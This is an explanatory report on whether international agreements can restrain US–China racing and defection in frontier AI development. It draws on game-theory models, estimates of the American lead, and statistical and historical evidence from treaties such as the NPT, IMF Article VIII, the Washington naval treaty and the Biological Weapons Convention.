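# Whether shared international governance regimes restrain frontier AI racing and defection

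## Racing, defection and shared regimes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Researchers, officials and some of the companies themselves have proposed international agreements to make the work slower or safer. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs, while others would send inspectors into data centres or move the work into a joint laboratory. Most assume that rivals who belong to common institutions will race and cheat less than rivals who do not.

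A regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that a group of states or companies accepts in one field. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, has a treaty (the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968), a body (the International Atomic Energy Agency) and a procedure for inspecting nuclear sites. A regime can also be much looser, such as a set of voluntary promises that several companies have all accepted.

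Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if rivals were not advancing. A company that releases a new model every month because customers pay for it is not racing if it would do the same without competitors. Nobody can observe what a developer would do if its rivals were not advancing, so much of the evidence comes from what the participants say they would prefer. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes most developers as wanting to catch up on safety before they accelerate further. If that is true and they accelerate anyway, they are racing. But such statements are easy to make, and a company may have other reasons for making them.

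Officials reason in a similar way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

### The actors and the American lead

The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers include large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and startups including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire judged that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was probably the most capable Chinese model at that time. Most of the Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a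 tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China.

Both governments matter, and so do several states that host no leading developer but control part of the chip supply. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory used beside the processor, and Japan provides materials and equipment. Any regime that works by counting or withholding chips needs the support of most of these governments. Washington already uses its position in the supply chain against China. The most advanced chip it licenses for sale to Chinese buyers is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centres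 where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Analysts usually measure the American lead by how many months a Chinese model takes to match what an American one could already do. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates this from models' public release dates and an index that combines results on many tests. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A more recent analysis, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts China six to seven months behind. It would add about two months to that because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers seem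 to release theirs quickly. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", meaning a follower's gains from staying close behind a leader.

Other estimates of the gap are similar. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six months at a forum in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap may widen to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. That argument seems to rest partly on Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measured a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills alone.

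Some analysts see hardly any American lead. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in April 2026, with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). These percentages compare test scores and depend heavily on the test. The Bloomberg figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. On Artificial Analysis's index, Tom's Hardware found the leading American model at 65 and the leading Chinese one at 47, a difference of about 28%. Good models score close together near the top of an easy test, so a two-point gap there can represent months of work. A lead measured in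 months is more useful to a government, which wants to know how long it could hold back before a rival passed it. A fair reading of the evidence puts the American lead at six to nine months.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, since Chinese projects that kept going would otherwise overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". ChinaTalk questions Amodei's calculation because followers have less to copy when the leader slows down.

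### Two levels of competition

AI companies race within a country as well as across borders. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, not only DeepSeek, and The Business Times describes a Chinese market with more than 1,100 large language models and a brutal price war. Domestic competition would continue under a regime that eased the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, while a pact among American companies would leave out the Chinese ones.

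Leicht and Singer describe what a slowdown would take. The industry would first have to agree on what a slower pace means, perhaps a limit on what models can do or on how much computing power goes into developing new ones. It would then need a way to check that every company was complying, such as independent evaluators who work inside each company with access to its models and internal records. After that, the government would have to turn the industry's agreement into law so that no company could defect, and eventually extend the arrangement to other countries. Not every frontier developer supported the September call, and Leicht thinks that if one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk" as before.

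The two levels also depend on each other, because governments sign treaties but companies train the models. Even a modest agreement between states needs domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that before the two governments could warn each other about AI incidents, each would need a system requiring its own companies to report them. International rivalry also affects domestic rules. Qian argues that the fear of losing to China has become a standing objection to any American rule on the pace of development. Domestic law may also obstruct a slowdown that makes sense internationally. Some lawyers and commentators think the president could use antitrust law to stop American companies from coordinating one.

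### Four kinds of defection

Defection means secretly or openly breaking, evading or abandoning a shared commitment for advantage. It takes four forms, and a regime that is good at stopping one may be unable to stop the others.

Most people first think of defection as a secret breach. For example, two governments might agree to cap the size of training runs, and one might then carry out a larger run spread across undeclared data centres. Enforcing the cap would depend on whether the other government could detect that run.

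Selective compliance is harder to identify. A member follows the parts of the agreement that are easy to keep and neglects the rest, or follows the wording but defeats the purpose. Suppose that several companies promise to delay the release of each new model for six months of safety tests. One of them delays release as promised, but its engineers use the untested model during those months to build the next one. ChinaTalk, discussing release delays in general, argues that they do not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

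A state can also gain an advantage by staying outside an agreement while others hold back. This breaks no promise, and inspections cannot prevent it because the state has not agreed to admit inspectors. China's first response to the September call suggests it might take this course. Its foreign ministry rejected slowing down and dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". This would become defection only if other countries did slow down and China used the time to catch up. Leicht and Singer also doubt that the refusal is permanent, since Beijing may change its mind once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

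Many treaties let a member withdraw after a period of notice. A government that had accepted a cap on training could announce that its security no longer allowed it to stay, wait out the notice period, and then openly start a training run above the cap. The notice would warn the other members, but how useful the warning is depends on what they can do in the time they have.

### Compliance and constraint

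Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever caused it, while constraint is behaviour that differs from what the member would have done without the regime. Often one occurs without the other. The simplest case is a state that signs a ban on a weapon it never wanted. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, for example, forbids its members to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. A landlocked country with no nuclear programme can join and comply fully without changing anything it does.

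The same thing can happen with AI, and so can the reverse. Suppose that a regime caps training runs at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or FLOP, the usual count of the calculations that go into training a model. Four imaginary developers join:

| Developer | Training run without the regime (FLOP) | Training run under the regime (FLOP) | Complies? | Constrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
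| B | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| C | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| D | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | No | No |

Developer A has too few chips to reach the cap, so the cap does not restrict it. Developer C broke the rule, but its training run was still 80% smaller than it would have been without the cap. An inspector who recorded only compliance would count A as a success and C as a failure, even though the regime slowed C and not A. If every member were like A, the regime could achieve full compliance without affecting the race.

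Since the question is whether regimes restrain racing, the test has to be constraint. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe the second column of that table for a real developer. States also tend to join agreements they already intended to keep, which researchers call the selection problem. Other causes can also produce the same behaviour as a rule. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu delayed its releases in late 2026 because it could get fewer advanced chips. If Zhipu had belonged to an agreement to slow development at the time, the delay would have looked like good-faith compliance.

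An agreement can still constrain members who like what it requires. A company may want to slow down but refuse to do so alone, for fear that its rivals will pass it. If an agreement gives it enough confidence in those rivals to slow down, the agreement has changed its behaviour and so counts as a constraint. The landlocked state, by contrast, would have behaved the same way whatever anyone else did.

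### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known international agreement limits the pace of frontier AI development. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, their leaders agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Britain hopes to win a safety "pact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. The pact would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

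## Why rivals race and what an agreement must change

A standard explanation of why rivals race is the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two rivals can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still end up racing, because each does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. A treaty that doesn't change these incentives will restrain neither side.

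### A game with two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries each choose whether to pause or advance their development of frontier AI. The chance of an AI catastrophe that ruins both countries is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both advance.

Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control, roughly the power that comes from having the most capable AI, is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if they make the same choice, but a country that advances alone gets all of it. Active development has a cost of 0.8 and pausing has a cost of 0.2, which a country bears even if a catastrophe follows. Its payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value it would then enjoy, minus its costs.

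| The country | Its rival | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × (1 + 0) − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Of the 1.5 that each loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

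Gan chose these numbers as an illustration, and the values of survival and control aren't based on evidence. Any payoffs in the same order produce the same race, so the explanation doesn't depend on exact values, but the numbers help show where the temptation comes from. A country that breaks out of mutual restraint gains the other half of control, which is worth 1.8 at a 10% risk of catastrophe. It loses 0.5 because the risk doubles, and 0.6 because development costs more than pausing. The net gain is 0.7. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, there would be no net gain.

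Signing a treaty changes none of these numbers by itself. A country that signs and then advances in secret still gets 3.2 if its rival keeps the promise and doesn't find out in time.

### If the game repeats

Governments deal with each other year after year, which can make promises easier to keep. Gan's game has only one round, so the following calculation extends its numbers and is not a result from the paper.

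Suppose that the two countries play the game over and over with the same payoffs. Each pauses for as long as the other does, and after a single breach both race forever. A country that breaks out then gets 3.2 once and 1.0 in every later round, instead of 2.5 in every round. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. Restraint pays if

2.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3.2 + δ × 1.0 / (1 − δ),

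which simplifies to

δ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

That threshold is low, since a government that cared about next year only a third as much as this year would still keep the agreement. The threshold rises if breaches stay hidden, because the violator collects 3.2 for longer. δ must be at least 0.56 if the rival takes two rounds to notice, and at least 0.68 if it takes three.

All of this assumes that the injured country can still punish the breach. If a breakout gives the winner lasting control, the race that was supposed to follow never takes place. The winner gets 3.2 in every later round, and since 3.2 is more than 2.5, no value of δ makes restraint the better choice. In Gan's game, nothing the other country does can reverse a successful breakout. Gan still accepts that regular renewal could make an agreement easier to sustain. Renewal probably helps most with small breaches,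 such as a late incident report or a training run slightly over the cap, which leave the other side able to respond.

### If advancing alone looks dangerous

Restraint can also become attractive when governments come to see a lone advance as riskier. In another extension of Gan's numbers, suppose both governments come to believe that a lone advance carries a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%. Breakout is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so a country that expects its rival to pause now prefers to pause as well. This preference changes once the perceived risk passes 34%.

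Racing remains stable, however, because a country whose rival advances gets 1.0 by advancing and only 0.4 by pausing. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust game, in which each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should pause only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will. Fear of catastrophe makes an agreement possible, but each side still needs a reason to believe that the other will pause.

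At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and model two firms that each want to stop if the other does, once risk is high enough. But if each firm thinks it too likely that the other would not stop under any circumstances, both race until disaster occurs.

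Formal models disagree about how far fear of catastrophe can restrain a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only slower development is stable when it is high, and either is stable in between. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

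Much of the disagreement seems to be about the prize for coming first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and can resume development at any time, so a firm that slows down does not lose everything. A large prize for the winner makes it harder to wait. If a country expects its rival to go ahead regardless, it cannot escape a shared catastrophe by staying behind. The size of the catastrophe then does not affect its choice, unless its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

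The gap between the rivals also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which two near equals are the most likely to race, because a small sacrifice of safety may decide who wins. A country with a comfortable lead may pause, but then the follower may race to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. If the result holds, the American lead may not make restraint easy, because it could put the two countries in either situation, depending on how much a few months matter.

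### What rivals know about each other

Trust requires information, so many proposals would have members share what they know about their own AI systems. The best-known model of an AI race suggests that sharing this information can backfire.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

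A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, while at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the probability of disaster for three cases: no team knows any capability (including its own), each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these probabilities:

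| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0% | 23% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0% | 13% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't realistic because developers know at least something about their own abilities. An institution for sharing information would move its members from the fourth column to the fifth. This raises the risk between bitter rivals. A leader that can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead, whereas a strong team that knows only its own strength can be careful. When enmity is low, only a very close race tempts the leader to give up safety, and sharing makes disaster less likely.

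The team with the highest score always wins in this model, even if its margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption. They consider two states and add luck, so that a lead only improves the odds. How much it improves them depends on the "decisiveness" of the race, m:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

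If the race's decisiveness, m, is 1, a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time. If m is 6, the same lead wins 95% of the time. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, and in the main illustration the switch comes at m = 6. In less decisive races, sharing this knowledge reduces the risk, because states that discover a wide gap compete less and states that discover a narrow one gain too little from cutting corners.

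Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the space race as an example of dangerous public information. The United States had not made speed a priority in its satellite programme, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it hurried and put its own satellite in orbit four months later. They contrast this with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a race. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they illustrate it more than they test it. Sputnik was also a surprise, and regular reports on Soviet progress might have caused less alarm.

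The most decisive kind of AI race would be one in which a lead of a few months determines the winner. Governments that believe they are in such a race may respond to a shared ranking of national capabilities by speeding up. A monthly report that one side was about to catch up could cause the sprint that the institution publishing it was meant to prevent.

But neither of these models includes an agreement. The players choose their safety levels once, and nobody can slow down in exchange for a rival slowing down. The models therefore show what may happen when rivals learn about each other's capabilities during a race, but they are little help in predicting what happens when inspectors check whether members are keeping a promise.

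Knowing whether rivals are holding back usually helps firms avoid a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms eventually stop if each learns quickly that the other has stopped, but if they learn too slowly, it becomes stable for both to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh also find that slower development is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until release.

Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged". Each firm would like to stop only after confirming that the other has. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for that confirmation, and at intermediate levels of trust this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Very fast detection restores it. Requiring everyone to stop on a fixed date might avoid some of this waiting.

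Given these results, an institution could report compliance but keep capability scores confidential. For example, inspectors might confirm that a data centre stayed under a compute cap but not reveal how good the resulting model was. This would not work for every rule, since checking a limit on capabilities requires measuring them.

Sharing can also give a follower a reason to accept limits. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower.

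### Is AI this kind of game?

Some researchers think governments are wrong to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. The paper begins with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each side gets 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the rival races.

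They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing leaves less time for safety research and for laws and institutions to adapt, and it increases the danger of nuclear war. Supporters of racing often reply that progress in AI will itself help researchers make AI do what its developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several dangers that would remain even if it did, including deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control.

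They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Progress might be so continuous that being one step ahead gives little power. A rival could also steal the leading model, train its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. In Gan's example, too, breakout is no longer worthwhile once control loses half its value.

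Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but their final numbers support this only narrowly. Racing and holding back are now both worth 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back 0. On these numbers alone, a country would never do worse by racing. The case for restraint therefore depends on their other claims, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

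They also deny that a race to AGI was under way in mid-2025, when they were writing. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed China racing to build AGI. If that was right, an American decision to race could have created the rivalry it was meant to win.

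Part of this dispute is about what "racing" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI before others. In a looser sense, companies can race even if no government is trying to reach AGI first.

The more important reply is that perceived stakes are enough to drive a race. Gan describes the risks in the game as the stakes "as governments perceive them", and Roussel and colleagues likewise argue that states act on the danger they perceive. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing will behave much as it would if the belief were true.

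The missile race of the 1950s, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss, shows how this can happen. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The mistaken belief had helped to start a buildup that continued after the belief was corrected, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

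The reply explains why governments race, but the critics may still be right about the remedy. If a race rests on a false belief, better evidence could weaken it without inspectors. Roussel and colleagues think beliefs about the danger are already shifting, and cite open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence doesn't cover the leaders who would sign an agreement. Beijing's response to the September call suggests persuading them may take longer.

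### What a regime can alter

A regime that is to constrain its members has to change at least one of four things:

- Beliefs about risk. In the example above, breakout stops paying against a restrained rival once governments put the danger of a lone advance above 34%. Joint research and shared incident reports could raise their estimates, though reassuring findings would lower them.
- The gain from breakout. A country has less reason to seek control if it expects a share of the benefits anyway, or doubts that a lead would last.
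- The chance of detection. If a rival that discovers a breakout in time can restore the contested race, the violator gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of this is enough to remove the gain, but inspections cost money, and the time left to respond may shrink as computing power grows.
- The cost of being caught. If a violator ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of timely detection would be enough. This works only if the other members would really carry out the response, even when it is costly or dangerous for them.

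## How agreements between rivals have held

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this record that treaties need little enforcement. They thought most breaches came from vague wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, and that members could deal with them through discussion, technical help and openness. If the same were true of AI, a governance regime could work without penalties.

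Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the selection problem could produce the same record. States choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The paper compares these states to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they play easy pieces.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deep treaty brings larger benefits but also makes cheating more tempting. Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. If both value the next period at 95% of the present one, the threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. With deeper cuts, the gain from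 cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

On this argument, good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one. The history of trade agreements seems to fit this view. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings and the right to retaliate take effect unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

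### The dispute over an IMF rule

The best-known attempt to separate compliance from constraint concerns a financial rule. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, members can promise not to restrict current-account payments, such as payments for imports. Each member decides when to make this promise and can't formally withdraw it. The IMF doesn't reward members for signing or punish them for refusing.

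*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) used yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, countries that had signed a legal promise not to restrict payments restricted them in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for countries that had not signed. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) had already analysed these data, allowing for differences in economic conditions, and found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Simmons attributed this to reputation, because a government that broke a legal promise would lose the trust of markets.

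Von Stein pointed out that many countries stopped restricting payments before they signed. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signature. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. A government's commitment to open markets could therefore explain both why it signed and why it complied afterwards, and nobody can measure that commitment directly.

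To solve this problem, she estimated three equations together, predicting whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. She let the unexplained part of signing correlate with the unexplained part of restricting. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on.

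Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. A country that removes its restrictions in order to join has changed its behaviour because of the treaty, even though it did so before joining. They also found that von Stein's method treated signature as nearly certain in 1,232 observations and so could not give reliable estimates. When they ran her model without the correction for selection, the estimated first-year effect was 14 points instead of 10. Most of the gap between her result and the original 27 points therefore came from other statistical choices, such as how to account for the time since a country last imposed restrictions.

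Simmons and Hopkins then made a simpler comparison, pairing signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and had similar economies, trade policies and political systems. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, although the range of uncertainty was 4 to 43 points.

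That estimate has its own weakness, because matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. In one of the matched samples, about two-thirds of the signatories still restricted payments in the year before they signed, and the IMF rarely let a country sign with restrictions in place. Part of the fall may therefore be due to the entry condition rather than the legal promise, though it would still be an effect of the regime.

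Both sides' estimates are far below the 50-point gap in the raw figures, so the raw gap exaggerates what the promise achieved, though it probably had some effect. How far this effect carries over to AI depends on why governments keep their word. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is the mechanism in dispute here. Breaking an AI agreement might also give a government a lead over a rival, which breaking Article VIII did not.

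### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in what is at stake. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five states to have them, and the other members promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. However, most members may never have wanted any.

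Before 2016, researchers disagreed about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they tried to account for the possibility that countries that join may already be less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Using data on each country in each year, they estimated how likely countries were to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and members had a 1.14% chance, about a sixth as high.

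CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any such study can settle the question. Governments that want nuclear weapons hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have different intentions. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended. Because few countries have ever built a bomb, reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. Still, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would need a very large effect to reverse their finding.

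Pressure from allies could be such a factor. If the United States threatened to withdraw its protection from a country, that country might both join the treaty and give up its weapons programme. In a matched comparison, the effect of the threat could then look like an effect of the treaty. There are also few comparable non-members, since almost every state had joined by the end of the 1990s and three of the holdouts (India, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons.

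The estimate, even if right, concerns only the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. The United States and the Soviet Union were both members of the NPT, and their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. An AI agreement modelled on it might keep more countries out of the race without slowing the leaders.

### Five agreements

Statistics are of little use for studying treaties with only a few powerful members, so most evidence on agreed limits between leading rivals comes from individual cases.

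| Agreement | What it limited | How members checked | Main breaches | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty (1922) and its successors | Battleships and aircraft carriers, later other warships | Declarations and intelligence, no inspections | Japan and Italy built oversized ships | Little response; the limits collapsed in the late 1930s |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme | Russia admitted it in 1992; members never agreed on inspections |
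| SALT and START (from 1972) | Long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, later warheads | Satellites, with site inspections under START | The Soviet Union built a radar that broke the linked missile defence treaty | Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Declarations and regular inspections | Syria and, according to Western governments, Russia used them | Sanctions and expulsions; members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |
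| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports, with independent air measurements | Factories in China used banned CFC-11 | China tightened enforcement and emissions fell |

The Washington naval treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and it constrained at least some of them. The United States scrapped 11 large warships already under construction, though Congress was reluctant to pay for a bigger fleet, so some of those ships might have gone unfinished anyway. Competition also shifted to cruisers. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, and navies built many more of them until a 1930 treaty limited those too.

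Downs and colleagues use the treaty as evidence against the view that breaches are mostly accidental. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than announced. Two American carriers weighed about 36,000 tons although the limit was 33,000. The United States justified the excess by citing a clause that allowed extra protection against air and submarine attack. The paper's most dramatic example, the battleship *Yamato*, is weaker evidence because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. The United States failed to detect most Japanese breaches, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about or suspected.

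The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so its compliance is little evidence that the convention constrained it. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then expanded its programme behind a network of apparently civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not demand an inspection. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Secrecy protected this violation of the Biological Weapons Convention for about 15 years. The convention may have helped Moscow, because the United States had given up the same weapons.

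Members later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defences against biological attack.

**From SALT to START.** The early agreements on strategic arms were shallow. The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add missiles on submarines and improve their existing missiles. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. Its limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build.

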